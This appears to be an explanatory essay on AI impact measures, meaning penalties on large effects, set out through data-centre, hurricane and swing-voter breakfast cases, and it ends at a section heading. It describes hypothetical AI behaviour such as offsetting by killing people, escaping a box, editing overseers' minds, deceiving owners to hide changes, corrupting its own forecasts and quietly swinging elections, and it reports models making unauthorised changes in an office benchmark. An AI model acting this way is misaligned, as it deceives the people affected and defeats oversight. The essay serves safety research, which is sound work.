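# Judging AI impact by physical change or by loss of human ability to predict and steer

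## What an impact measure is, and three answers to what counts as impact

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an AI system's action affects the world. AI safety researchers have worked on such rules since the mid-2010s, mostly so that a designer who cannot list every harm a capable system might cause can penalise large effects in general, and leave the system to find a less disruptive way of doing its task. The designer must first decide what makes an effect large. Three possible answers are the amount of physical change, the change in people's ability to get what they care about, and the loss of people's ability to predict, understand and steer what happens. A penalty based on one answer can allow an action that a penalty based on another would block.

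### What a task leaves out

The goal a designer gives an AI leaves out most of what people care about. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) illustrates this with everyday instructions. An AI told to keep spam out of an account could do so by shutting down the internet, and one told to destroy cancer cells could do so by killing the patient. The designer can add exceptions, but a more capable system needs a longer list of them.

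In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split the reward a designer has in mind into two parts. One concerns the task, and the other concerns how the system should treat its surroundings whatever the task is. Designers get the second part wrong more easily, since it has to cover everything that could happen besides the task. Penalising change is a rough substitute for it. Lindner and colleagues argue, following earlier work, that people have already arranged much of their environment to suit themselves, so a system that leaves it mostly unchanged will probably do little damage.

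Current systems show the gap on a small scale. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), Tao Tan, Yue Sun and colleagues gave eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. They checked every change a model made against a list of changes the user had authorised. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the model also made a change outside the list, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked for a reply to a customer. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked before acting. On the unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%. The test counts breaches of permission, so some of the extra changes may have done no harm.

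OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, already names controlling side effects as one way to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, adds that a model should control real-world side effects carefully when it fills in the details of an underspecified task. Neither document puts a number on side effects. The office test could do so because its designers were able to list the permitted changes for each task. Nobody can write such a list for the open world, and an impact measure is meant to work without one.

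The standard example comes from Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Someone tells a very capable AI to paint all cars pink. It could use ordinary paint, or it could release microscopic machines that coat the cars and keep copying themselves after the last car is done. Both plans turn the cars pink, and the second may well be faster and miss fewer cars. A designer who never thought of self-replicating paint will not have forbidden it, but a penalty on large effects would still count against it.

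Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, gives a reason to expect "large" to be easier to define than "bad". A plan's effect on everything people care about is complicated because it depends on human values, but it may be possible to bound it from above by something much simpler, roughly the plan's effect on everything. If that bound is small, the effect on what people care about is small too. Yudkowsky adds that aliens with quite different minds, working on the same problem, could plausibly arrive at a measure that humans would also regard as safe.

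The pink cars also show where this hope is weakest. Even ordinary pink paint has consequences, such as owners gasping and asking what happened to their cars. No one wants the AI to prevent that, for instance by interfering with people's eyesight. But if the designer exempts everything that follows from the finished task, the further copying of the pink machines is exempt too. Arbital's entry concedes that the obvious way to distinguish the two is that people are content with the owners' surprise and not with the copying, and a designer who has to make that distinction must again define "bad". The entry looks for a more neutral test (perhaps most ways of painting a car lead to surprised owners, and only a few lead to runaway machines) but doesn't settle on one.

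### The penalty and its weight

Most proposals share a form that Armstrong and Levinstein wrote down:

U = u − mR

Here u is the score for the task, R is the impact, and m is a positive weight that sets how much each unit of impact lowers U. The AI chooses whatever makes U as large as possible.

The penalty reliably limits impact only if u has an upper bound. Suppose u counts paperclips without limit, m is 1, and turning a continent into factories has an impact of one billion. An AI that could make two billion paperclips that way would score one billion, compared with 0 for doing nothing. A larger m would only raise the number of paperclips needed to outweigh the penalty. If u instead runs from 0 to 1, like the share of cars painted pink, doing nothing still scores 0, but a plan with impact R scores at most 1 − mR. Any plan with an impact above 1/m therefore scores worse than doing nothing.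 Armstrong and Levinstein also want a score close to the maximum to be fairly easy to reach. Otherwise the AI has reason to use all the impact it is allowed to paint the last few cars in locked garages.

Recent designs have the same requirement. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds an agent's objective from five weighted terms, with low impact fourth and the task last. The proof that low impact takes precedence over the task requires the low-impact weight to exceed the task weight by a factor proportional to B, the bound on the task reward. If the task reward were unbounded, no finite weight would be enough.

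R has no upper limit in Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, so a tiny chance of an astronomical penalty may outweigh everything else for an AI that weighs outcomes by their probability. Arbital's entry describes a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could come close to zero. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort making tiny probabilities even smaller. The penalty for extreme outcomes must therefore not grow faster than their probability shrinks.

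The designer must also choose m, the weight on the penalty. If m is too small, the penalty prevents little, and if it is too large, the AI does nothing useful. m also has to convert between units, because task score and impact may not be on comparable scales. Armstrong and Levinstein think it unsafe to follow the natural procedure of starting with a very large m, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI begins to work. A designer might lower m a million times with no effect, then skip past the useful settings to a dangerous one on the next step. There may even be no useful settings, because news that the AI had done anything at all could alter economic policy or the course of AI research. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have the system adjust the weight as it runs, raising it after each bad outcome and lowering it after good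 ones, so that the long-run rate of bad outcomes settles at or below a chosen target. This suits faulty code, where people can tolerate some failures, but is of little help where the first failure would be the catastrophe.

Alex Turner, who developed one of the best-known impact measures, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that even if developers could reliably set how much impact an AI may have, he would expect "some pretty bad competitive dynamics" around that setting. Developers would have an incentive to raise the limit because those who allow more impact get more done.

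### Compared with what?

Impact is a difference, so an impact measure needs a baseline, a course of events to compare with the results of an action. The baseline need not be good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that work on side effects uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging how well the AI performs.

The simplest baseline is the world as it stood when the AI started. Naiff and Goel (2023) reject it in *Low-impact agency* because other people and natural processes also change the world, and an AI penalised for every departure from the starting state would have a reason to prevent those changes.

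Armstrong and Levinstein instead measure impact against a world in which the AI was never switched on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The AI then compares what it expects if the signal arrived with what it expects if the signal failed. Later researchers mostly use a similar baseline, in which the AI exists but has done nothing since the start.

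Both versions create an incentive to undo the task. Lindner and colleagues retell an example where a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so once the robot has its reward, it can reduce its measured impact by putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting, and it can do much more harm in other cases. Arbital's entry gives the hypothetical example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been without the cure.

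A stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo earlier actions. At each moment the AI compares its next action with doing nothing from that moment on, so the effects of its past actions become part of the baseline. Once it has saved the vase, putting the vase back in danger would count as a new impact. But some undoing is desirable. For example, when a robot opens the front door to go to the shops, the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the robot shuts the door again. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the broken vase when it opens the door, and shutting the door does not reduce that penalty. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither baseline distinguishes desirable undoing from undesirable undoing.

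Doing nothing can also be dangerous. When an AI is driving on a motorway, the stepwise baseline at every moment is a car with no driver, which would probably crash. Another problem arises when two AIs share a job and each would take over if the other stopped. Each can calculate that its own inaction would change almost nothing, so the measured impact of each is near zero, whatever they do together.

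### Three conceptions of impact

The form and the baseline don't specify what R should count. Suppose a town floods every spring, and its residents ask an AI to move the river into a new channel across empty land. The AI does this competently, and the houses stay dry. Was the impact large?

On the physical-change conception, impact is how different the state of the world becomes. By this measure the AI has had a large impact, because it has shifted an enormous quantity of earth and water, drained one bed and flooded another. The change is just as large even though the residents asked for it. This conception is the closest to Yudkowsky's upper bound, and it is attractive because nobody has to tell the AI what people value.

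On the value-based conception, impact is how much an action changes someone's ability to get what they care about, so it differs from person to person. The residents can now keep their houses dry, which is a large and welcome change. A miller on the old riverbed has lost a livelihood, and someone in another country is unaffected. *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019) makes the same point with a traffic jam, which is a big deal to commuters who are running late and hardly matters to anyone else. This kind of measure follows what people mean by "a big deal" much more closely, but the designer must decide whose goals count and find a way to represent them.

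On the epistemic conception, an action's impact is how much it reduces people's ability to predict, understand and so steer what happens. If the new channel is a plain ditch with a gate at its head, the town's engineers can tell how high the water will stand and can send the river back, so the impact is small even though digging the channel moved a lot of earth. If the AI instead keeps the river in place with hundreds of small gates, which it resets every minute by a method no engineer can follow, the houses are just as dry. But the residents can no longer tell what the river will do if the AI stops, or how to get a different result, so the impact is large.

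### Predicting, understanding and steering

The epistemic conception treats three abilities as one, but the river example shows that they can change independently. Predictive ability is how well people can forecast events and the results of their own actions, not how easily others can forecast what those people will do. It does not require understanding. Sailors had usable tide tables long before anyone could explain the tides, and the residents may learn from experience that the AI's gates always keep the water below the second step of the quay, without knowing how. Understanding does not guarantee prediction either. An engineer can know exactly why a river floods and still be unable to say in January how high the water will be in April.

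Steering is choosing an outcome and reliably bringing it about. Knowledge helps, but steering also requires means, such as a gate, a pump, the money to run it, legal permission and enough time. A village downstream may know when a flood will arrive but have no way to stop it. If the AI changes the password on the gate controls, the engineers still know everything they knew the day before, but they can no longer operate the gate. A measure that counted only lost knowledge would record no impact. People can also have the means without the knowledge, as when residents control every switch but don't know what the switches do.

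Guidance for present-day AI agents already treats some of these things separately. A developer can let people follow what an agent does and why without letting them interrupt or control it, or the reverse. OpenAI's white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* has one section on the first, which it calls legibility, and another on the second.

The three conceptions agree about many actions. Self-replicating paint that consumes a city causes vast physical change, ruins people's ability to get what they want, and leaves nobody in control, while repainting one car has little impact under any of the three. The cases that follow lie between those extremes and were chosen because the conceptions lead to different verdicts on them.

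## Cooling a data centre: counting physical changes in chaotic weather

Suppose an AI has to keep a data centre cool. It could do nothing, run the chillers as usual, or bring on a new ice age, which would cool the building more efficiently. The ice age would have the largest effect, so a measure of physical change should rank it far above running the chillers.

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small disturbances grow until they alter the whole weather pattern. Warm air from the chillers is enough to put nearly every molecule of air, some months later, somewhere it would not otherwise have been. An ice age also moves nearly every molecule, so the two plans are about equal when measured by displaced air.

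A companion case replaces the ice age with hurricanes. The AI can steer storms onto industrial countries until those countries no longer emit the greenhouse gases that make the data centre hard to cool. Ordinary cooling also changes where hurricanes go, but those hurricanes happen to hit empty land. The total number of hurricanes is the same under both plans, so a global count can't be used to distinguish steered hurricanes from accidental ones, whereas average temperatures would be enough to distinguish an ice age from ordinary cooling.

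Both cases rest on the sensitivity to small changes that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered in a simple model of moving fluid. RealClimate's *Butterflies, tornadoes and climate modelling* (2008) traces the phrase "butterfly effect" to Lorenz's 1972 paper on whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Pielke and Shen, who study chaos in Lorenz's models, argue that this is not plausible in the real atmosphere. The data-centre cases don't depend on such a small disturbance, since a large building gives off far more heat than a butterfly.

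### Three ways to count change

The simplest physical measure counts the variables an action affects. Arbital's entry on low impact rejects it with the example of a twitching thumb. The twitch slightly changes the thumb's pull on everything around it, and the effect eventually reaches atoms on the far side of the galaxy. Every action therefore affects practically everything and gets the highest possible count.

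A designer could instead add up how far each atom moves from where it would have been if the AI had done nothing. This solves the problem of the thumb, because a negligible force moves an atom a negligible distance, but not the problem of the air. It also gives more weight to larger masses. All the people on Earth have about a ten-millionth of the mass of the atmosphere, so killing everyone would barely change a total that wind already dominates. Naiff and Goel retell a similar argument about orbits, in which an AI's work might unbalance the Earth slightly and leave the planets noticeably out of place in a billion years. By this measure, the death of every human would be trivial compared with the displacement of the planets.

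A sum over atoms has another weakness, which is that it falls to zero if the AI comes to model the world as quarks and finds no atoms in it. Arbital's entry therefore considers a general distance, a rule that says how far apart two outcomes are in whatever terms the AI uses, whether particles, quantum fields or chess moves. Developers could then watch the same penalty at work in early, simple versions of the system. The impact of a plan is the expected distance between what follows from it and what follows from doing nothing:

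R = E[distance(outcome of the plan, outcome of doing nothing)]

Nobody knows how to write such a rule, and it would fail anyway because weather is chaotic. Suppose one hurricane will come ashore this season and is equally likely to hit any of a hundred stretches of coast. Whether the AI affects the hurricane accidentally by running the chillers or deliberately aims it at a chosen city, there is a 99% chance that it lands on a different stretch from the one it would otherwise have hit. The expected distance is the same in both cases.

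### When every action gets the maximum penalty

A penalty that is equal for all actions can't influence the choice between them. In the previous section's formula, U = u − mR, suppose the task score u is 0.90 for ordinary cooling, 0.95 for causing the ice age and 0 for doing nothing. Let R be 1, its maximum, for anything the AI does, and 0 for doing nothing. Ordinary cooling then scores 0.90 − m and the ice age 0.95 − m. The AI causes the ice age if m is below 0.95 and does nothing if m is above 0.95, but it never chooses ordinary cooling.

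The result is worse if the baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. An idle AI still moves electrons, so even doing nothing may incur the full penalty, in which case the ice age scores highest at every value of m.

Developers might not notice the fault in time. Arbital's entry describes an AI that, early in training, models the world as a few objects with few causal links. Most of its actions seem to leave most things unchanged, so the penalty works and the AI chooses plans with few side effects. Later it learns enough physics to see that every action affects everything. The penalty is then the same for every option and no longer influences the AI's choices, possibly when the AI is already too capable for anyone to shut down.

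Even in simple simulated worlds, penalising an agent's side effects can worsen its performance without making it safer. The agents in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) built or removed patterns of cells on a grid. Some of these worlds were otherwise still, and others kept changing at random. Penalising side effects during training almost always made the agents worse at their task. On one already difficult task, even mild penalties almost completely stopped the agent from finding the exit, and its safety score did not improve. Something other than randomness may have caused that failure.

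### When the lowest penalty goes to the wrong plan

A distance measure can go wrong in the opposite direction if an AI is powerful enough to control the weather, because the AI can lower its score by holding the world to the baseline. Arbital's entry describes a hypothetical AI that builds a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the air, or spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies on its expected course. The AI might also edit its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. A cruder measure could give its lowest score to freezing all matter in place.

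The task's good results also count as departures from the baseline, so the offsetting problem from the previous section applies here too. An AI that has to cool the data centre with the least possible change has a reason to keep people from getting much use out of it.

### Coarse variables and foreseeable change

Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world by a list of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds count as the same if every variable on the list has the same value in both, even if their individual molecules are in different places. The designers would need millions or billions of variables, diverse enough that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. The number of combinations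 grows so fast that three hundred yes-or-no variables allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The AI then estimates how likely each combination is if it is on and if it is off:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not X)|

Here X is the event that the AI is switched on, w is a possible world, and V_w is the list of values the variables take in w. R is the largest gap between the two probabilities. The coarse description is necessary because an exact description of a world would include whether the AI is running, so every exact world would be impossible either with the AI on or with it off. For the same reason, the list has to leave out the AI's own electricity use, though it can include a whole country's.

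Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates them. Their definitions can also be rough. "The Shanghai stock exchange" could mean the signal on a particular wire, since the variable only needs to change when the AI does something drastic.

The order of the steps matters as much as the choice of variables. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012), an early version of the proposal, the AI estimates each probability first and then subtracts. If it estimated the difference between the two worlds directly, as the expected distance does, it would report a large impact because it could predict that a hurricane would land somewhere else, even though it couldn't predict where.

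Consider whether a hurricane hits a certain city this year. With the AI off, the risk is 3%. Ordinary cooling moves storms around unpredictably, so the risk is still 3%, and R = |0.03 − 0.03| = 0. If the AI steers a hurricane towards the city, the risk is 95%, and R = |0.95 − 0.03| = 0.92. Suppose steering has the same task score as the ice age, 0.95, and m is 1. Ordinary cooling now scores 0.90, steering scores 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03, and doing nothing scores 0. The AI therefore chooses ordinary cooling, as it would at any m above about 0.054.

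Steering would probably disturb other variables as well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit of detailed weather prediction at about ten days for any intelligence. An AI therefore could not aim a hurricane months ahead with a single puff of warm air. It would have to make new adjustments every day, and these would be hard to keep from affecting billions of variables.

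### The sneeze and the hurricane

In the discussion under Armstrong's 2012 post, Yudkowsky objected that even with coarse variables, the AI would still have an incentive to hold the world still, and would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a bounded task score solves this problem. If the penalty for the nanotechnology is reliably larger than the highest possible score, and some modest plan still scores higher than doing nothing, the AI will choose the modest plan.

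Yudkowsky then imagined an AI in a sealed box that answers a mathematical question. Its answer makes someone sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI works this out, escapes, and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. Christiano replied that a hurricane depends on a huge number of other random events. Even given the sneeze, the probability of the hurricane stays at its ordinary background level, so the AI has nothing to correct.

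Christiano has the better argument about the weather, and the ten-day limit supports it. But some side effects are predictable. Another participant gave the example of an answer that proves a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. In Yudkowsky's example, a researcher ends a relationship because of the answer, and the AI then goes to extreme lengths to reunite the couple. As a fallback, Christiano proposed counting only effects outside the box during the next hour, and destroying the machine before anyone reads the answer. Yudkowsky responded that the safety would then come entirely from the confinement rather than the impact measure.

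For effects that people do want, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing only worlds in which the task succeeded. Suppose that at the end of the summer the operators announce that the data centre stayed cool, and call this announcement A. The penalty becomes:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, A) − P(V_w | not X, A)|

The new customers cancel out because they appear on both sides of the comparison. An ice age would still count as impact, because human engineers don't cause one by keeping a building cool. The method requires success to be reasonably likely without the AI, so it suits cooling better than a task nobody else could do.

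For a harder task, such as aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid, Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two AIs. Each calculates one coordinate, and its objective counts only worlds in which the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI can give its coordinate and still count as having low impact. The method fails if the AIs can see each other working.

### One number from billions of variables

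The 0.92 figure depends on the hurricane being the only variable. V_w is a complete list of values, so each added variable divides the probability among more combinations. With ten unrelated variables, each as random as a coin toss, every combination that includes the hurricane splits into 1,024, and the largest gap falls to 0.92/1,024, or about 0.0009, even though the city is in just as much danger. With billions of random variables, R would be practically zero unless the AI fixed nearly all of them at once.

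Armstrong's 2012 post instead adds up the gaps over all combinations. In the hurricane example this gives 1.84, however many unrelated variables are on the list. But tiny changes also add up. Suppose ordinary cooling shifts each of a billion independent variables from a 50% chance to 50.1%. Someone who observed all of them could tell almost for certain that the AI is on. The sum is therefore close to its maximum of 2, and the penalty is again almost as large as possible.

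The largest gap on any single variable is 0.92 for the steered hurricane and 0.001 for the trivial changes. This measure suits the purpose better, but it misses changes that appear only in combinations of variables, such as two power stations that used to fail independently and now always fail together.

### The measure depends on what the AI knows

Both probabilities in the formula are the AI's own estimates, so R counts only changes that the AI can foresee. Naiff and Goel think any workable measure needs this limit, since even lifting a finger eventually changes who is born. Armstrong and Levinstein see the limit as an advantage. If the AI can't trace an accidental consequence, its two estimates are similar and the consequence hardly counts. A deliberate effect does count, because an AI can't steer a storm to a city without some idea of where the storm will go.

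The same physical event can therefore have a different impact for different AIs. Suppose warm air from the chillers will send a storm to the city. An AI with ordinary forecasts puts the risk at 3% whether or not the chillers run, so it finds no impact. An AI with perfect forecasts puts the risk at 100% with the chillers on and 0% with them off, so it finds the maximum impact. It would find the same for any action that changed any variable on the list, and the penalty would again fail to distinguish running the chillers from causing the ice age. Chaos rules out perfect forecasts of the weather, but it doesn't rule out perfect forecasts of everything else.

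A value of m chosen for one version of an AI may therefore be wrong for the next, which forecasts better. Naiff and Goel found little research on how impact measures behave as an AI's model of the world improves. They also warn that an AI could lower its measured impact by corrupting its own forecasts. They think the incentive to do this is stronger than the better-known incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because underestimating its impact would free the AI to pursue its goals in the real world.

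The repair began as a measure of physical change but now depends on the AI's knowledge, whereas the epistemic conception is about what people can predict. If an AI replaced the city's weather service with forecasts that no meteorologist could check, R might hardly change, provided that the storms and the other listed variables stayed the same.

### Poison with unknown victims

Arbital's entry raises the objection that counting only foreseeable effects might make it acceptable to release poison into the environment as long as nobody knows who will get hurt. Suppose the AI cools the data centre with a toxic fluid and empties it into a river upstream of a city of a million people. About 8,000 residents die in a normal year, and the AI expects the poison to kill 1,000 more but can't predict which ones. Each resident's risk of dying that year rises from 0.8% to 0.9%, a difference of only 0.001.

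Coarse variables deal with this version of the objection, because the AI can foresee that more people will die without knowing who. If deaths in the city normally stay between 7,700 and 8,300 a year, then "more than 8,500 deaths this year" is almost certainly false without the poison and almost certainly true with it, so the gap on that one variable is close to 1.

The same variable also penalises a cure that saves 1,000 lives if the list includes a matching lower threshold. The designer could penalise only increases in deaths, but that again means telling the AI which changes are bad. Naiff and Goel accept this and conclude that the choice of variables must depend on what people value.

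Total deaths also wouldn't reveal a poison that killed 10,000 people in a year, scattered over every country. Around 60 million people die in the world each year, and the extra deaths would be too few to stand out from the normal variation. Counting deaths from one rare disease might reveal them, if the AI could foresee which disease the poison causes.

No list of variables helps if the AI does not know that the fluid is poisonous. It then predicts the same number of deaths with or without the fluid, so R is zero. For example, manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic refrigerants, but chemists did not work out until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. A forecaster in 1930 who listed ozone levels and skin cancer as variables would still have found no impact.

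## Breakfast for a swing voter: impact as what an observer could infer

An AI cook makes breakfast for Charlie, a fickle voter, on the morning of an election that Charlie's vote will decide. Without the AI, Charlie would eat apricots and vote for Alice. Charlie would prefer biscuits, which any cook might serve. If the AI serves them, Charlie will vote for Bob, and the AI will have changed the government.

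Armstrong and Levinstein, who introduced a shorter version of the case, think this should not count as high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung an election that close. Their voter is also unpredictable. Under the penalty from the data-centre case, biscuits have no impact if the cook can't tell how Charlie will react to them, and the greatest possible impact if it knows exactly, in which case it would serve apricots instead.

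Apricots may be the right answer. An AI that works in millions of kitchens will affect many close outcomes, and if it tips them all in one direction, it puts real selection pressure on the world. By luck alone, a given party would win twenty evenly matched elections in a row about once in a million tries, so such a streak is unlikely to be chance even though each result could easily have gone the other way. A cook that chooses breakfast only to please its customers would help both parties about equally, so much depends on whether the election influences the choice.

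In a variant of the case, the AI can make a mega-breakfast that is more delicious and nutritious than any existing breakfast and too difficult for any other cook. Charlie will vote for Norman after a normal breakfast and for Meg after the mega-breakfast. Serving the normal breakfast seems safer here, since Meg can win only through something that would not exist without the AI. But this election is just as close, so anyone who allows the biscuits because the election is close would have to allow the mega-breakfast too. A possible reason to allow only the biscuits is that another cook might have served them anyway. If other cooks serve biscuits 40% of the time, the AI raises Bob's chance of winning by 60 percentage points when it serves them, whereas it raises Meg's by 100 when it serves the mega-breakfast.

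### How much it matters to know that the AI is on

A person who plays chess against the computer Deep Blue can't predict its moves but can predict the result. *The mathematics of reduced impact* uses this example to argue that a powerful AI's aim is the most important fact anyone can know about the future. By contrast, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (Armstrong, 2013) describes a low-impact AI as one that people could be unaware of and still make roughly accurate predictions.

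Armstrong and Levinstein turn this into a formula:

R = max over u′ and S of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, not X)|

X is again the event that the AI is on. Each u′ is a utility function, which scores possible futures by some set of preferences, and S is any subset of a large set of facts that could be true whether the AI is on or off. For every combination of u′ and S, the AI compares the scores it expects if it is on and if it is off. R is the largest difference between the two. Utility functions have no natural unit, so we assume each ranges from 0 to 1.

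Suppose someone cares only about whether Alice wins, and the election is even without the AI. If the cook knows that its biscuits will elect Bob, this person's expected score falls from 0.5 to 0, so R is at least 0.5. If the cook can't predict Charlie, the expected score is 0.5 with or without the AI.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an AI could choose a set of utility functions likely to include everything people may care about. Designers would add many other functions to close loopholes, and leave out any that depend directly on whether the AI is on. Naiff and Goel restate the measure for single actions, so an AI could score each possible breakfast against doing nothing.

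Choosing the facts is harder. Suppose S includes the exact count of the other votes and Charlie's reaction to each breakfast. Given those facts, biscuits are certain to lead to Bob's election and apricots to Alice's, so the gap is 1, even if the cook doesn't know them. This contradicts the verdict that the breakfast has low impact. Enough detail about the atmosphere would also produce a gap of 1 for warm air from a data centre, and every action would again get the maximum penalty. S must leave out such details, but Armstrong and Levinstein give no rule for choosing what it includes.

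*The mathematics of reduced impact* also considers how an AI changes the importance of other facts. Normally, the name of the next US president matters more than the fact that some complicated combination of lights and sounds could hack the human mind. If an AI plans to take over the world this year, the order is probably reversed. A penalty on such reversals would push the AI to rely only on facts that were going to matter anyway. But Armstrong had no clear way to measure importance.

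### How soon the records give the AI away

The undetectability measure starts from a different intuition. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that if nobody can tell from all the evidence available today whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact.

Human examiners would not be enough to check an AI in this way, since it might hide its effects from them or leave no humans alive. *Reduced impact AI* (Armstrong, 2013) instead imagines a smarter AI examining a slice of the future. Nobody has to build this ideal reasoner, because the real AI only estimates what it would conclude. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a slice about fifty years ahead. An ideal reasoner with every record from that time might always be able to detect the AI, so they measure how much of the evidence it would need:

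R = the smallest share ρ for which E′[P(g | X, b) / P(g | not X, b)] > 10, or for which the same holds with the fraction inverted

g is a random sample containing a share ρ of the records, b is background knowledge from before the AI started, and P is the ideal reasoner's probability. E′ is the AI's own estimate of the average. They admit that the threshold of 10 is somewhat arbitrary. They expect an AI that reorganises the world to leave traces everywhere, so a small sample would reveal it.

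Suppose there are a million independent records, and each is 1.01 times as likely with the AI on as with it off. The factors multiply, so the reasoner needs 232 records for their product to pass 10, and R is 0.000232. If each record is instead twice as likely with the AI on, four records are enough, since 2 to the power of 4 is 16, and R is 0.000004.

A larger R therefore means less impact. If a designer put this R into the usual formula, U = u − mR, the AI would gain by being as conspicuous as possible. The designer instead needs a penalty that rises as R falls. A penalty of 1 − R is about 0.9998 in the example with 232 records and 0.999996 in the example with four, so it hardly distinguishes them. A penalty of 1/R distinguishes them easily, at about 4,300 and 250,000, but its denominator can come close to zero, a problem Arbital's entry warns about. The negative base-10 logarithm of R also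 separates the two examples, at 3.6 and 5.4, and grows much more slowly than 1/R.

Real records are rarely independent. If Bob wins, fifty years of laws and newspapers will be different, but the only evidence they provide about the cook is that Bob won. Suppose Bob had an even chance of winning without the AI, and the cook made his victory certain. His victory is then twice as likely with the AI on, so the ratio stays at 2 however many newspapers the reasoner reads. The cook can therefore deliberately decide a national election without being detected. If it does the same in four separate elections, the ratio reaches 16 and the reasoner detects it.

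A cook that influenced each election less could continue much longer. Suppose it raises its favoured party's chance of winning each election from 50% to 50.5%. A win for that party multiplies the ratio by 1.01 and a loss multiplies it by 0.99, so the average factor is 1.0001. The expected ratio would pass 10 after about 23,000 elections, by which time the cook would have changed about 115 results.

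The average can also exaggerate. Suppose only one of a million records carries any evidence of the AI. It is a receipt with the cook's serial number, and it is a billion times as likely with the AI on as with it off. A reasoner who draws one record has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the receipt, but the expected ratio is already about 1,000. The measure therefore gives a harmless receipt the greatest possible impact. If the designer used the median ratio instead, the reasoner would need to draw about half of the records. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) warns more generally that the strength of evidence can vary by about as much as its average, which Alan Turing already knew from his wartime work.

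The average ratio of "on" to "off" also depends on which worlds it covers. In worlds where the AI is off, the average is exactly 1 for any sample, a result that *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing-Good Identities for Bayes Factors* (2026) calls the Turing identity. It can exceed 10 only in worlds where the AI is on.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested a more practical relative of this idea. Agents learned from a flawed reward and were penalised for reaching situations that were unlikely under a baseline policy. An observer who saw such situations could tell that the agent was no longer following the baseline. In a blood glucose environment, the penalty kept the distribution of glucose levels close to the baseline's. Across five environments, penalising unusual situations consistently worked better than penalising unusual actions. The baseline was an existing policy, so the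 designers needed one whose results they could accept.

### Detecting an AI and steering events

The measured impact depends on whose knowledge counts. When the AI cook knowingly gets Bob elected, it knows its impact is large. An ideal reasoner with the later records finds Bob's victory only twice as likely with the AI on as with it off, and Charlie's neighbours suspect nothing. An ideal reasoner is harder to fool than ordinary people, who are the easiest observers to fool, but using one makes the penalty depend on the AI's guess about what a mind far more capable than its own would infer.

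A designer can't learn from any of these observers whether people can still predict and steer events. An AI that publishes signed flood warnings is easy to detect, and it helps people predict floods better. The cook that elects Bob takes the decision away from the voters, though its influence is hard to detect. Deep Blue's opponent can detect the computer and predict the result but can't change it.

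The importance measure comes closer because it uses the facts in S. Suppose polls pick the winner 95% of the time with the AI off and 50% of the time with it on. Each party still wins half of all elections, so the overall expected scores don't change. But if S contains the fact that polls favour Alice, the expected score of Alice's supporter is 0.95 with the AI off and 0.50 with it on, a gap of 0.45. A designer who limited the facts to those people know and use could therefore detect some losses of predictive ability. But the measure would also penalise an AI that made the polls more accurate, and it would miss changes in what people can do about a forecast.

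### Hiding the pink car

If an AI's impact is judged low when observers can't detect it, the AI has a reason to conceal what it has done. In the pink-car example, the owner would ordinarily post about the new colour online, and friends would reply. The AI can prevent this by tricking the owner into not noticing the change.

Suppose the owner's reaction would eventually lead to a million independent records, each 1.01 times as likely with the AI on, and the trick cuts that number to a thousand. The reasoner needs 232 records either way, so R rises from 0.000232 to 0.232. With the logarithmic penalty, the trick lowers the AI's penalty by 3m, where m is the weight on impact. The AI will deceive the owner unless doing so lowers its task score by more than 3m.

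An ideal reasoner could still find the paint, and perhaps signs of the trick. Using such a reasoner as the examiner makes concealment harder, but it also gives the AI a reason to destroy physical evidence. Arbital's entry points out that an AI may be unable to edit people's brains to keep them from noticing a change until it grows more capable, so early tests might not reveal the problem.

The designers have to hide the AI too. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend a sealed box, mainly to keep people outside from seeing whether the AI is active, so that its mere existence has no effect. They also consider putting a person or a chatbot in the box to send a message if the AI is off, because otherwise any coherent message would show that the AI is on. The penalty then encourages the AI to imitate the chatbot perfectly and do nothing more. Supervisors who want to know what the AI is doing would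 have to work against that incentive.

### Allowing the effects people want

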